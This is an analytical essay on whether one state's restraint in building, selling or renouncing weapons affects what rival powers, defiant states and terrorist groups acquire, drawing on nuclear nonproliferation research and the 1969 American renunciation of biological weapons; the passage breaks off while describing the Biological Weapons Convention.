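# Do a state's choices about weapons and technology affect what terrorists and defiant states acquire?

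## The question, the actors and the ways influence could travel

Governments decide whether to build a weapon, keep it, sell it abroad, publish how it works or give it up. Other states and armed groups watch these decisions, and sometimes buy, copy or steal the weapons and designs that result. *Proliferation* is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. Much of arms control rests on the hope that one state's restraint slows proliferation. That hope is weakest with *undeterred actors*, which are states and groups that seek a weapon despite threats of punishment. North Korea and al-Qaeda are the usual examples. Such actors can still respond to other things, such as the price of a weapon or what their neighbours own.

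Fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In the 1960s, some forecasters thought 20 to 25 could soon have them. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number had barely changed in the thirty years before he wrote, as South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired them. He lists several explanations from the literature, including a widely shared norm, rules to uphold it, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. With so many causes at work at once, it is hard to say how much any single government's restraint contributed.

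### The two stock arguments

People who oppose restraint usually reason like this:

1. Terrorists and defiant states heed neither threats nor norms.
2. Whether they acquire a weapon therefore does not depend on what a law-abiding state decides.
3. If the law-abiding state holds back, its enemies will have the weapon and it will not.
4. Restraint therefore only weakens the state that practises it.

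Thomas Callender, then a defence analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, came close to the pure form of this argument in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017). He called a ban on autonomous weapons "symbolic at best" because it would bind only lawful nations. Palantir, an American company that sells software to armies and police forces, made the same case in a manifesto of April 2026. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), the company held that AI weapons will certainly be built and the question is who will build them. Fortune (2026) quotes its prediction that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates", and interprets the passage as an answer to technology workers who object to military contracts.

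The argument on the other side runs:

1. States and groups judge which weapons are useful and acceptable partly by what leading states do.
2. A leading state that gives up a weapon shows that a serious power can do without it.
3. Others will then want the weapon less, and some will drop it or never seek it.
4. Restraint therefore reduces proliferation.

The second argument, in this bare form, has more critics than defenders. In 2009 Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, ridiculed the idea that Kim Jong Il would curb his nuclear ambitions because Washington and Moscow had cut their arsenals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Reductions and Nonproliferation* (2009) dismissed this as a straw man and cited the foreign-policy writer David Shorr, who knew of nobody expecting a "spontaneous change of heart" in Tehran or Pyongyang. Shorr wanted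 the cuts because he thought they would help the United States gather other countries behind pressure on Iran and North Korea. Evidence about Kim Jong Il's feelings can't settle that claim, because it is about how those other countries would respond.

### The gap in the first argument

Step 2 of the first argument does not follow from step 1, because an actor that does not respond to deterrence can still respond to other kinds of influence. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) defines a deterrence strategy as a threat or action that raises the adversary's perceived costs, combined with an offer of something better if the adversary holds back. The deterring state must itself impose the costs, at least in some circumstances. Deterrence works only if the adversary understands the threat and weighs it.

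They then list the reasons people give for thinking that terrorists cannot be deterred: terrorists are irrational, they are committed enough to die for their cause, and they have no "return address" at which anyone could retaliate. Even if all of this is true, such a group must still get its weapon from somewhere, and none of these reasons affects where. If a rule takes a part off the market, the group cannot buy it, whether or not it knows about the rule.

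Davis and Jenkins, two analysts at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion after their sponsors asked them what al-Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could put it at risk. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002), they report that they found Cold War deterrence a poor model, so they widened the study to influence in general. They were sceptical about deterring terrorists, and writers often cite them for this, but they concluded that a government needs more instruments, not that nothing it does matters.

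Step 1 is also too sweeping. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose means that serve them, and that parts of their support networks are less committed than the core. Those parts may yield to threats, particularly early in the long preparation for a major attack.

The first argument is much stronger with an added premise, that the actor has a *substitute*, meaning another source of the capability that is good enough for its purpose. Callender adds this premise, since he holds that the technology is already within everyone's reach. But the argument then depends on whether a given actor has a substitute for a given weapon, which may or may not be true. Heritage had earlier published work with the opposite emphasis. Sokolski (1994), in *Proliferation*, argued for export controls as a means to "prevent future Iraqs". The two authors wrote 23 years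 apart and need not agree, though it is possible to doubt treaties and still believe in controlling supply.

Step 4 has a smaller flaw. A state that gives up a weapon loses protection only if having the weapon protected it. For example, an army that destroys its poison gas can keep the gas masks that protect its soldiers.

### Five routes

Influence on an undeterred actor could travel by several routes, and they do not all point in the same direction.

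The *supply route* runs through what an actor can buy, copy, steal or learn because a state made or released it. Even an actor who doesn't fear punishment needs weapons or know-how, and a state can make these easier to get. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a military version in which the enemy's spies obtain blueprints or its officers study new tactics, and when war comes "we battle our own inventions". Bostrom argues that if a leading state can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing faster does not lengthen its lead. Both sides just reach more destructive weapons sooner, so a state that is already far ahead may do better to go slowly.

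Even specialists in nuclear weapons disagree about how much the supply route matters. R. Scott Kemp, whose research Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarised, thinks it is a mistake to believe that most countries need foreign technology to make a bomb. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that traditional controls largely did not affect sellers such as Russia, China and North Korea. He accepted that controls might in some cases slow a programme, make it more expensive or stigmatise it.

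The *demand route* is the way a state's choices change how much others want a weapon. A state's weapons may make others feel unsafe and want their own. Indian leaders have often named China's bomb as a reason for India's, according to *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf. Demand also rises when someone shows that a weapon works, because others then know the effort won't be wasted. Restraint can raise demand too. Some critics fear, Knopf reports, that an ally that doubts its protector's arsenal will want one of its own, though his research on such guarantees suggested that allies care more about the quality of the relationship than the number of warheads.

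The *attention effect* occurs when a state's programme or public warnings give an actor the idea of seeking a weapon. In the same way, a school that warns its pupils against sniffing a particular brand of glue will give some of them the idea. Bostrom explains that the effect can matter even when every fact is already public, because someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, and experts who discuss their worst fears shorten the search. Secrecy does not reliably prevent this, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. A government can therefore trigger the attention effect by building a weapon, warning about it, or dramatically announcing that it will withhold it.

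A *norm* is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, which people maintain through approval, shame and sanction. Most smokers now go outside when they are at a friend's dinner table, for example, though hardly any law requires it. The hope is that states and armed groups will come to treat some weapons the same way. Davis and Jenkins thought that an older taboo against mass-casualty attacks might have disappeared by 2002. They found little historical evidence that such attacks are easy to restrain once they become normal, but noted that societies have established taboos, lost them and re-established them. A norm may affect even the worst offender indirectly, by influencing his banker or an engineer he hopes to recruit.

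The last route, the one Shorr had in mind, is pressure from third states, which a state can organise more easily if it shows restraint itself. It will struggle to win their support while it does what it wants them to condemn. Its restraint may not influence the offending state, but it may make other states more willing to act. Knopf, in a brief for the Belfer Center, bases his strongest argument on resentment of double standards. States without nuclear weapons face demands for new inspections from states that have not kept their own side of the bargain, and some may refuse to cooperate even where refusal hurts their interests. He expects better behaviour by the nuclear states to bring a modest benefit. A bipartisan commission of the US Congress, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, saw no positive effect of unilateral American reductions on Iran or North Korea, but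 thought that some other countries might withhold their support if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps.

### Why others must believe the restraint

Supplying weapons or technology affects what others can acquire regardless of what anyone believes, but restraint meant to calm a rival or win over a third state has to be believable. A government can easily announce peaceful intentions it doesn't have. A *costly signal* is more credible because it is an act that an insincere actor would lose too much by taking. For example, a used-car dealer can signal that his cars are good by offering a two-year guarantee, because the guarantee would bankrupt a dealer who sold bad cars.

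James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways state leaders can signal their interests. They can *tie their hands*, so that their own public will punish them later if they break their word, or *sink costs* by paying at once for something like a mobilisation of troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so also makes war more likely at the outset. Fearon conceded that, puzzlingly, the logic that should rule out bluffing does not always hold in real crises.

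In Fearon's account, leaders want to prove that they will fight. A state that practises restraint wants to prove something closer to the opposite, and even an honest state must give something up to do so, because a government that scraps a useful weapon loses it. CSET, a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI and added burdens that come later. One example is a system of accounting for the AI chips in a country's data centres, which the country would have to maintain for years.

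### Four kinds of actor

At least four kinds of actor matter here, and each has its own reasons to respond or not to a state's choices, so "terrorists and rogue states" is too coarse a category.

*Rival great powers* can build most things themselves and have intelligence services that follow what other powers do, so one would expect them to respond mainly through demand and to read costly signals most closely. Supply can still matter to them. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, recounts how the Soviet Union obtained nine foreign machines for about $17 million, after which American crews could hear Soviet submarines at about five miles instead of a hundred. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating would cost $30 billion. This before-and-after comparison probably overstates the machines' effect, since the Soviet navy may have been quietening its submarines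 by other means at the same time. The purchase does show that a superpower found equipment worth buying abroad.

*Defiant smaller states* have ministries and money but often lack some component or skill, and they tend to worry more about a neighbour than about the rest of the world. Others can also put pressure on them through trade. Pollack (2011) judged that the two most effective policies on missiles had been diplomacy over export controls, which reduced supply, and pressure from other governments on the importers.

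*Organised armed groups that hold territory or seek recognition* resemble small governments in some respects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) counted 92 groups that fully control territory and 138 that contest it. Of these, 81% had done so for at least four years. The ICRC estimates that 204 million people live in such areas. A group that governs people and hopes to join peace talks can be harmed by a bad reputation, and it is easier to locate. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that negotiates with armed groups, reports that it dealt with 186 of them in 2025 and secured 15 new commitments. These are promises counted by the organisation itself, so they show willingness to sign more than conduct in the field. Trager and Zagorcheva give an example involving a threat, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines. The Philippine and American governments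 met some of the group's political goals, then made clear that it could lose those gains if it worked with al-Qaeda.

*Small terrorist cells* have no territory, few members and often little technical skill. Appeals to reputation affect them least, and no costly signal is likely to reach them. For the same reasons, they depend heavily on what others have already made cheap and simple, and on which ideas catch their attention. Davis and Jenkins warn against treating even these terrorists as one type, since the label covers both anti-American "martyrs" and members of right-wing militias in the United States, and some of them limit their violence.

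The boundaries leak. Islamic State governed cities and also inspired attackers who had never been near them.

### Delay without prevention

The *counterfactual effect* of a decision is the difference it makes, compared with the opposite decision, to whether an actor gets a capability, when, at what cost and at what quality. People who say "they got it anyway" have considered only whether the actor got it. In an invented case, a state has developed a new weapon and must choose between selling it freely and keeping it back. The figures show how many years after the decision each actor obtains the weapon.

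| Actor | If the state sells | If it withholds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power with its own programme | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| Defiant state that buys abroad | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years |
| Armed group that builds from parts already on sale | Year 2 | Year 2 | None |
| Small cell that waits for a cheap, simple version | Year 3 | Year 9 | 6 years |

By year ten all four have the weapon, whichever way the state decided, but withholding can still affect how long an owner has it before a defence exists. Suppose a defence becomes available in year 4. Selling gives the defiant state three years with the weapon during which nobody can stop it, while withholding eliminates that period. A count of owners in year ten would miss this difference. The decision makes no difference for the armed group, so the first stock argument is correct in that case.

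Withholding a weapon can also reduce how many a buyer gets by raising the price. A buyer with $1 million could have bought twenty weapons at $50,000 each, but can buy only five if the only other seller charges $200,000. Withholding can backfire, however, if announcing it prompts a cell to look for the weapon two years earlier than it otherwise would have.

Only an invented table can show both columns for the same actor, and the actors that are easiest to see are a misleading sample. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have worked against the spread of nuclear weapons but that selection hides their success. A government that fears sanctions enough never starts a programme, so it leaves no case to study. Those that carry on in the open have the least to lose, and anyone who studies only them will conclude that pressure always fails.

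## The American nuclear arsenal and states that seek the bomb

The longest-running debate about whether restraint spreads is over nuclear weapons, and much of it concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Nearly every other country has joined as a state without nuclear weapons, promising never to acquire them and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, these countries get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from all parties, in Article VI, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

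*Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) recounts that China's first nuclear test in 1964 turned the Johnson administration towards a global nonproliferation treaty, and that Soviet leaders wanted one too because it would keep Germany and Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet drafts contained no duty to disarm. States without the bomb later insisted on one to balance their own pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. Argentina still criticised the result as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

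Governments still disagree about what Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Most states without nuclear weapons think it obliges the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to achieve disarmament, and the International Court of Justice supported them in a non-binding opinion in 1996. Others consider disarmament only an aspiration, because the article sets no deadline and describes no means of verification, while the articles on nonproliferation are precise.

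The question mattered in 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to make it permanent. The nuclear powers committed to banning all nuclear test explosions and negotiating an end to the production of bomb material. Arms Control Today's *Time for a Systematic Analysis*, from late 2008, quotes the president of the 1995 conference, who thought members agreed to make the treaty permanent largely because the test ban was close to adoption. The United States signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

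The *linkage claim* is that disarmament by nuclear-armed states increases support for nonproliferation elsewhere. In his brief for the Belfer Center, Knopf distinguishes direct from indirect linkage. In direct linkage, what the nuclear powers do with their weapons triggers proliferation by others. In indirect linkage, their failure to disarm leads other states to stop helping with enforcement, so a government determined to get the bomb faces fewer obstacles. Most critics deny that any link exists. Some predict a reverse link, in which American cuts make nervous allies want their own bombs.

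### Five groups of arguments

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to collect every argument on both sides and sorted them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. Each heading includes arguments from both sides.

Those who think existing arsenals lead other states to seek the bomb for security have their best example in India, whose leaders cite China's bomb. Sceptics reply that governments worry about particular enemies, not the world's stock of warheads. Harold Brown and John Deutch, both former Pentagon officials, wrote in 2007 that "nothing that the U.S. does to its nuclear posture will directly influence" a country that wants the bomb. Scheinman reviews Pakistan, Israel, India, North Korea and Iran and finds a security motive in every case, but no case that a failure of arms control explains. Even in India's case, the alarm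 was that China had the bomb at all, and a China with two-thirds as many warheads would have been about as alarming. The security argument therefore applies much better to abolition, or to a rival next door, than to American reductions.

The institutional argument is that states that want disarmament have few ways to get it, so they bargain by withholding things the nuclear powers want. Scheinman lists proposals that have stalled for years as a result, including making tougher inspections a legal standard and penalizing abuse of the treaty's withdrawal clause. South Africa warned in 2005 that the treaty is "not an à la carte menu". A sceptic can answer that grievance is not the only motive. Many of the same governments defend a right to enrich uranium because they may want to do it one day, and they would presumably keep defending it even if the United States cut its arsenal again.

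Supporters of the argument from norms think that nuclear powers advertise the bomb's value whenever they call it indispensable. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reflects this thinking, and its supporters drew on the campaign against anti-personnel mines. Some 80 states had signed by the time Scheinman wrote, but none of them had nuclear weapons or protection under the American nuclear umbrella. The argument also fits poorly with history, since states agreed on the norm against new nuclear powers in the late 1960s, when the American arsenal was close to its largest ever.

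Domestic politics could matter in a country that has not decided whether to seek a bomb, because opponents can point to the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament and advocates can point to their hypocrisy. But the decisive changes are often purely internal. Brazil and Argentina dropped their presumed programmes after each moved from military to civilian rule, and North Korea's programme helps keep a dynasty in power. Arms Control Today cautions that foreign ministry officials may blame American policy while the people who run the technical programme have other motives.

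Knopf's strongest argument, which is based on resentment of double standards, assumes that governments may behave like people in a well-known experiment. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and another accepts or vetoes the split. Many people veto a small share, even though they then get nothing. However, a foreign ministry is made up of many people, and its anger may be a negotiating position. Suspicious people also explain away concessions. A government that already distrusts Washington can say that the Americans scrapped only obsolete weapons.

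Knopf concludes that neither side's arguments apply everywhere, and infers that some linkage probably exists, stronger in some cases than in others. This inference is slightly hasty. If critics cannot show that linkage is always absent, it may exist somewhere, but the effect could still be close to zero, and only evidence can establish its size.

### Counting warheads

The crudest test is to look at what happened to proliferation as the American and Russian arsenals shrank. Senator Kyl told the Senate in 2010 that the cuts had "had no discernible effect on nuclear proliferation". Iran and North Korea did speed up their secret programmes during the 1990s and 2000s, while the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology on the black market. India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998. But over the same period South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan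 returned the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Suppliers tightened their export rules, and the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. One can choose cases to support either view, and Scheinman calls the record "largely inconclusive".

A more careful test came from Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*. He took the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and looked for a relationship with three kinds of behaviour by other governments:

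- whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
- whether they gave sensitive nuclear assistance to states without the bomb
- how they voted on nonproliferation in the United Nations Security Council

He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them. The result held when he measured American weapons in other ways and when he examined subsets of the data.

Kroenig argues that security, economic and political conditions drive these decisions, and that American posture explains little or nothing once an analysis accounts for them. Earlier statistical research had identified some of these conditions. According to *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014), states were more likely to acquire the bomb if they had enough industry, faced an intense rivalry or received nuclear help from a more advanced state. Controlling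 for such conditions matters because a country in a dangerous region might seek the bomb whatever Washington did.

Kroenig's null result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the linkage claim. If large cuts to the American arsenal reliably discouraged other states from seeking the bomb, some sign of that effect should have appeared in his results. But the test has several weaknesses.

A warhead count may measure the wrong thing. The American stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 in the 1960s to about 5,000 by 2011, but few governments would see 5,000 warheads as a sign of willingness to do without them. Knopf makes this point against critics who cite the cuts. States without the bomb say they look for policies that reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, and ratifying the test ban would impress them more than retiring old warheads. The Senate's rejection of the test ban in 1999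 was probably the decade's clearest American signal on disarmament, though it did not change the number of warheads.

There are also few data points. The American arsenal has the same size in a given year whichever other state is being studied, so 67 years of data contain only 67 values of it. These values rise and then fall fairly smoothly, which makes it hard to separate their influence from that of other things that changed on a similar timetable, such as the end of the Cold War. Only nine states other than the United States have ever built a nuclear weapon, so there are only nine acquisitions to explain. Suppose that restraint cut the rate of acquisition by a third and that a government practised it for half of the period. We would expect between five and six acquisitions in the unrestrained half and between three and four in the other. But if restraint had no effect, chance alone would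 produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about half of the time. Exploration and pursuit are more common than acquisition, so Kroenig had a better chance of detecting an effect on them, though secrecy makes it difficult to say when such programmes started.

His analysis of Security Council votes comes closest to testing indirect linkage and deserves some weight, but it covers only part of what third states can do. The Council has fifteen members, five of which are the recognised nuclear powers. A recorded vote does not show how far the sponsors weakened a resolution to get it through, whether customs officers enforced it afterwards, or whether a government accepted tougher inspections of its own facilities.

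Kroenig's analysis may also have left out the American weapons that other states fear most. In *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace*, Leah and Lowther (2017) object that Kroenig did not consider where the United States deploys its conventional forces, which other countries are more likely to face in a war than nuclear weapons. They argue that North Korea sought the bomb to offset American conventional superiority and paid little or no attention to the shrinking American nuclear arsenal. Three American cabinet secretaries said something similar about North Korea and Iran in a 2004 report to Congress. If this is right, American choices about weapons did affect these governments' desire for the bomb, and a count of nuclear warheads would miss that effect.

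### Third states

David Shorr answered Kyl and Richard Perle that cuts to the American arsenal would win other countries' help. In further arguments that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, he said disarmament would stop other governments from making American policy the subject of every meeting. He thought that no regime is immune to outside pressure and that even Iran and North Korea have interests that weigh against building an arsenal. He also wanted tough diplomacy and a remote threat of conventional force alongside moral authority.

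For American arsenal cuts to restrain a state that seeks the bomb, they must win over other governments, those governments must apply pressure, and the pressure must change what the state does. Most of the evidence concerns the first step. In a private survey, diplomats from 16 states without nuclear weapons ranked the test ban and a ban on producing bomb material above further stockpile cuts as proof of commitment to disarmament. Diplomats from Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan said in anonymous interviews that progress of this kind would help them work with developing countries on nonproliferation. Arms Control Today, which reports both, acknowledges that it is difficult to separate rhetoric from reality here. Diplomats who want disarmament have a reason to say it will lead to cooperation even if it will not.

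Events in 2010 offer a better test than interviews. In April, the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. In May, NPT members reached consensus at their review conference. In June, the Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran, with Russia and China in favour. The sequence looks like the one Shorr hoped for. But Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions because they had just negotiated a fuel-swap deal with Iran, and Russia's vote may have owed more to improved relations with Washington than to any view about disarmament. The cuts may have helped a little with Moscow, but they did not win over Brazil and Turkey, and states without nuclear weapons are the ones the cuts are usually meant to persuade.

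Scheinman sees no direct evidence that progress in arms control has produced the political support needed to repair the nonproliferation system, but he does see governments withholding support to demand disarmament. Both could be true if governments withdraw support when disarmament stalls but don't offer more when it advances. In that case, restraint would prevent a loss of support without producing a gain, and researchers looking for gains would find none.

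### The effect of the treaty itself

The linkage claim matters much more if the NPT prevents proliferation, because resentment that weakens the treaty could then help the bomb spread. Almost all members have kept their promise under the treaty, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty restrained them, because countries choose whether to join and many members never wanted the bomb.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why it is hard to measure whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. Some countries join with no interest in nuclear weapons. Others want the bomb but join under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hinder them. In others, a government that wants nuclear weapons comes to power after the country has joined, and regrets the commitment.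 All of them claim to be peaceful, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant association.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on what was known about it. They then paired observations with similar estimates, one from a country that had joined and one from a country that had not, and compared how often each group pursued the bomb. The estimated probability of pursuit in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

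Matching works only on what researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants the bomb tries to look like one that doesn't, so some pairs will not be truly alike. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that only a very large hidden difference would reverse their finding. The CSIS essay calls their estimate the most credible available but expresses doubt that statistics can ever settle the question.

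Part of the NPT's effect may come from detection. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that judging the treaty a failure because North Korea got the bomb overlooks the screening, monitoring and verification that come with membership. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectorate. Detection gives other states time to respond, although it does not ensure that they respond well. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built the bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

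None of this shows that the treaty's survival depends on American disarmament. Members stayed in through decades of complaint about Article VI, which suggests that most of them value the treaty for its own sake. Broken promises plausibly do a smaller, less visible harm by making members less willing to accept strong inspections, so that violations are detected later.

### Allies who might want their own bomb

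Kyl and Perle did believe that the American arsenal prevents proliferation, because allies who trust American protection have no need for a bomb. A panel that advised the State Department under President George W. Bush called this the single most important reason many allies had not acquired nuclear weapons. Some of its members counted 31 countries under the American nuclear umbrella. The panel feared that a weaker umbrella could start a cascade of proliferation in East Asia and the Middle East.

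There is fairly good evidence that nuclear guarantees discourage states from seeking the bomb. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, whose work Gartzke and Kroenig summarise, used improved data to resolve a conflict between earlier studies. They found that states with a nuclear guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb. Washington also used pressure, which Scheinman credits with an outsized part in ending secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s.

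A security guarantee is different from a large arsenal, however. The United States has cut its stockpile by more than four-fifths from its peak, and no ally has built a bomb in response. Critics of disarmament cite Kroenig's finding of no detectable relationship between arsenal size and proliferation to argue that cuts do not affect whether enemies seek the bomb. But the same finding counts against their claim that cuts would lead allies to seek it. Although his sample may be too small to detect either effect, that problem affects both arguments equally.

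Japanese and Australian officials have said both that they need the American nuclear umbrella and that they would welcome steps such as the test ban. Knopf's research on security guarantees found that allies judge their protection mainly by their relationship with Washington. A president who questions whether an ally is worth defending could therefore do more to encourage that ally to build a bomb than a treaty that removes several hundred warheads.

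### Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

North Korean and Iranian leaders have been fairly open about which foreign events impressed them. They talk about governments that lacked the bomb and then fell, and give little prominence to American warhead reductions.

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003. According to Arms Control Today, fear of American military power influenced the decision, but there is little evidence that American nuclear weapons in particular played much of a role. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, whom the rebels killed. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament deal a trick to weaken Libya before an attack. After a North Korean nuclear test in January 2016, the country's state news agency cited Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi as rulers who were destroyed after losing or surrendering their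 nuclear programmes. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, said in March 2011 that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and he compared Libya's position unfavourably with Iran's.

Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom pledged to respect its borders. Russia broke that pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so it is unclear whether Ukraine could have turned the inherited warheads into a working deterrent. A few days into the 2022 invasion, Khamenei said publicly that it showed Western support for friendly governments to be a mirage. He was talking about relying on Washington, but someone who wants a bomb could easily use the same point to argue for building one.

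These statements should be partly discounted, since a government that wants the bomb for prestige or conquest will still say it is for defense. North Korea tested its first two bombs in 2006 and 2009, before NATO intervened in Libya, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them, though it may well have made North Korea less willing to trade them away. The wars in Iraq began before those tests and could have influenced North Korea's decision. India's army chief reportedly concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that one should not fight the Americans without nuclear weapons.

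Fear of American force has pushed states both towards and away from nuclear weapons. It seems to have helped persuade Libya to disarm, and it may have helped persuade North Korea to agree to a nuclear freeze in 1994. But a government that gives up its programme out of fear needs to believe that it will be safe afterwards. Promising to leave disarmed states alone is therefore a form of restraint that matters directly to defiant states, and Libya's fate made that promise less credible.

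### The treaty in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) urged the Trump administration to accept the offer and start work on a successor treaty.

Pressure to expand the American nuclear arsenal had been growing for some time. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for doing so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, and in 2024 a Biden administration official raised the possibility of expansion if adversaries' arsenals stayed on their current course. In this case, Chinese and Russian weapons increase American demand for nuclear weapons.

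Testing policy has moved in a similar direction. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test its nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. But diplomats had long treated the test ban as the main proof of good faith, so if the linkage claim is right, the announcement alone did harm.

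In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without a consensus document, as the previous two had. In an opinion piece, *Deterring an Attack on the U.S. Trumps Non-Proliferation?*, Heritage Foundation analyst Peters (2026) argues that the United States tried for 40 years to reach a world without nuclear weapons and that "no one has followed". This overlooks Russia, which made deep cuts alongside the United States, though he is right that China has been expanding its arsenal. He reports that South Koreans and Japanese increasingly discuss having their own nuclear arsenals, and he proposes new American weapons in Europe and the western Pacific to reassure allies. He would reluctantly let the nonproliferation system become irrelevant if deterring an attack on the United States takes more warheads.

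Scheinman found that the conferences tend to succeed when arms control is going well and fail when it is not, but found no direct evidence that their success or failure affects who seeks the bomb. Any damage from a failed conference may take time to appear. Anderson and Bell (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is losing its effect because the balance of power has become less favourable, domestic politics has polarised and the United States has less legitimacy. Only the decline in legitimacy has much to do with Article VI, and American disarmament could not fix the other two problems.

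Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by March 2026 Iran was at war again. That month the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation carried an item on whether the conflict would start a new arms race, with the headline quotation "No one speaks of taking out Kim Jong Un". A government that compares Iran with North Korea could easily conclude that the bomb has protected North Korea from attack. That is only part of the explanation, because North Korea's alliance with China and its artillery within range of Seoul helped to protect it for decades before its first nuclear test.

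## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet programme

The United States gave up biological weapons, which spread disease or use poisons made by living things, but has only cut its nuclear arsenal. Its biological weapons decision is therefore better evidence of how other governments respond when a leading state abandons a whole class of weapon. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. Within a few years Soviet leaders had approved a huge secret expansion of their own programme.

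### What Nixon gave up and why

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work when Nixon ended it, and the Army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with both lethal and incapacitating agents. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins.

Nixon acted after a six-month National Security Council review of chemical and biological weapons, in which every relevant agency took part. The reviewers concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had nuclear weapons as an alternative, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that the United States would use them to answer a germ attack.

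Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued that the United States should give up biological weapons even without Soviet goodwill. These weapons can kill large numbers of people for a small fraction of what nuclear weapons cost. The United States already had nuclear weapons and would gain little from another way to destroy a city, but a poor state without them would gain a great deal. If American scientists carried on, they would prove that biological weapons worked and develop methods that others could copy. By stopping, the United States would reduce both demand for the weapons and the supply of knowledge about them, and so protect its own lead.

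Britain gave up its biological weapons before the United States did, probably in the late 1950s, but did not announce it, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the history of biological weapons. The decision therefore could not set an example for governments that did not know about it.

### The treaty and the expansion

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which American officials opposed in 1967 and 1968. Nixon reversed this policy on the day of his announcement by endorsing the principles of the British draft. Soviet diplomats had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 they accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological weapons.

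American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

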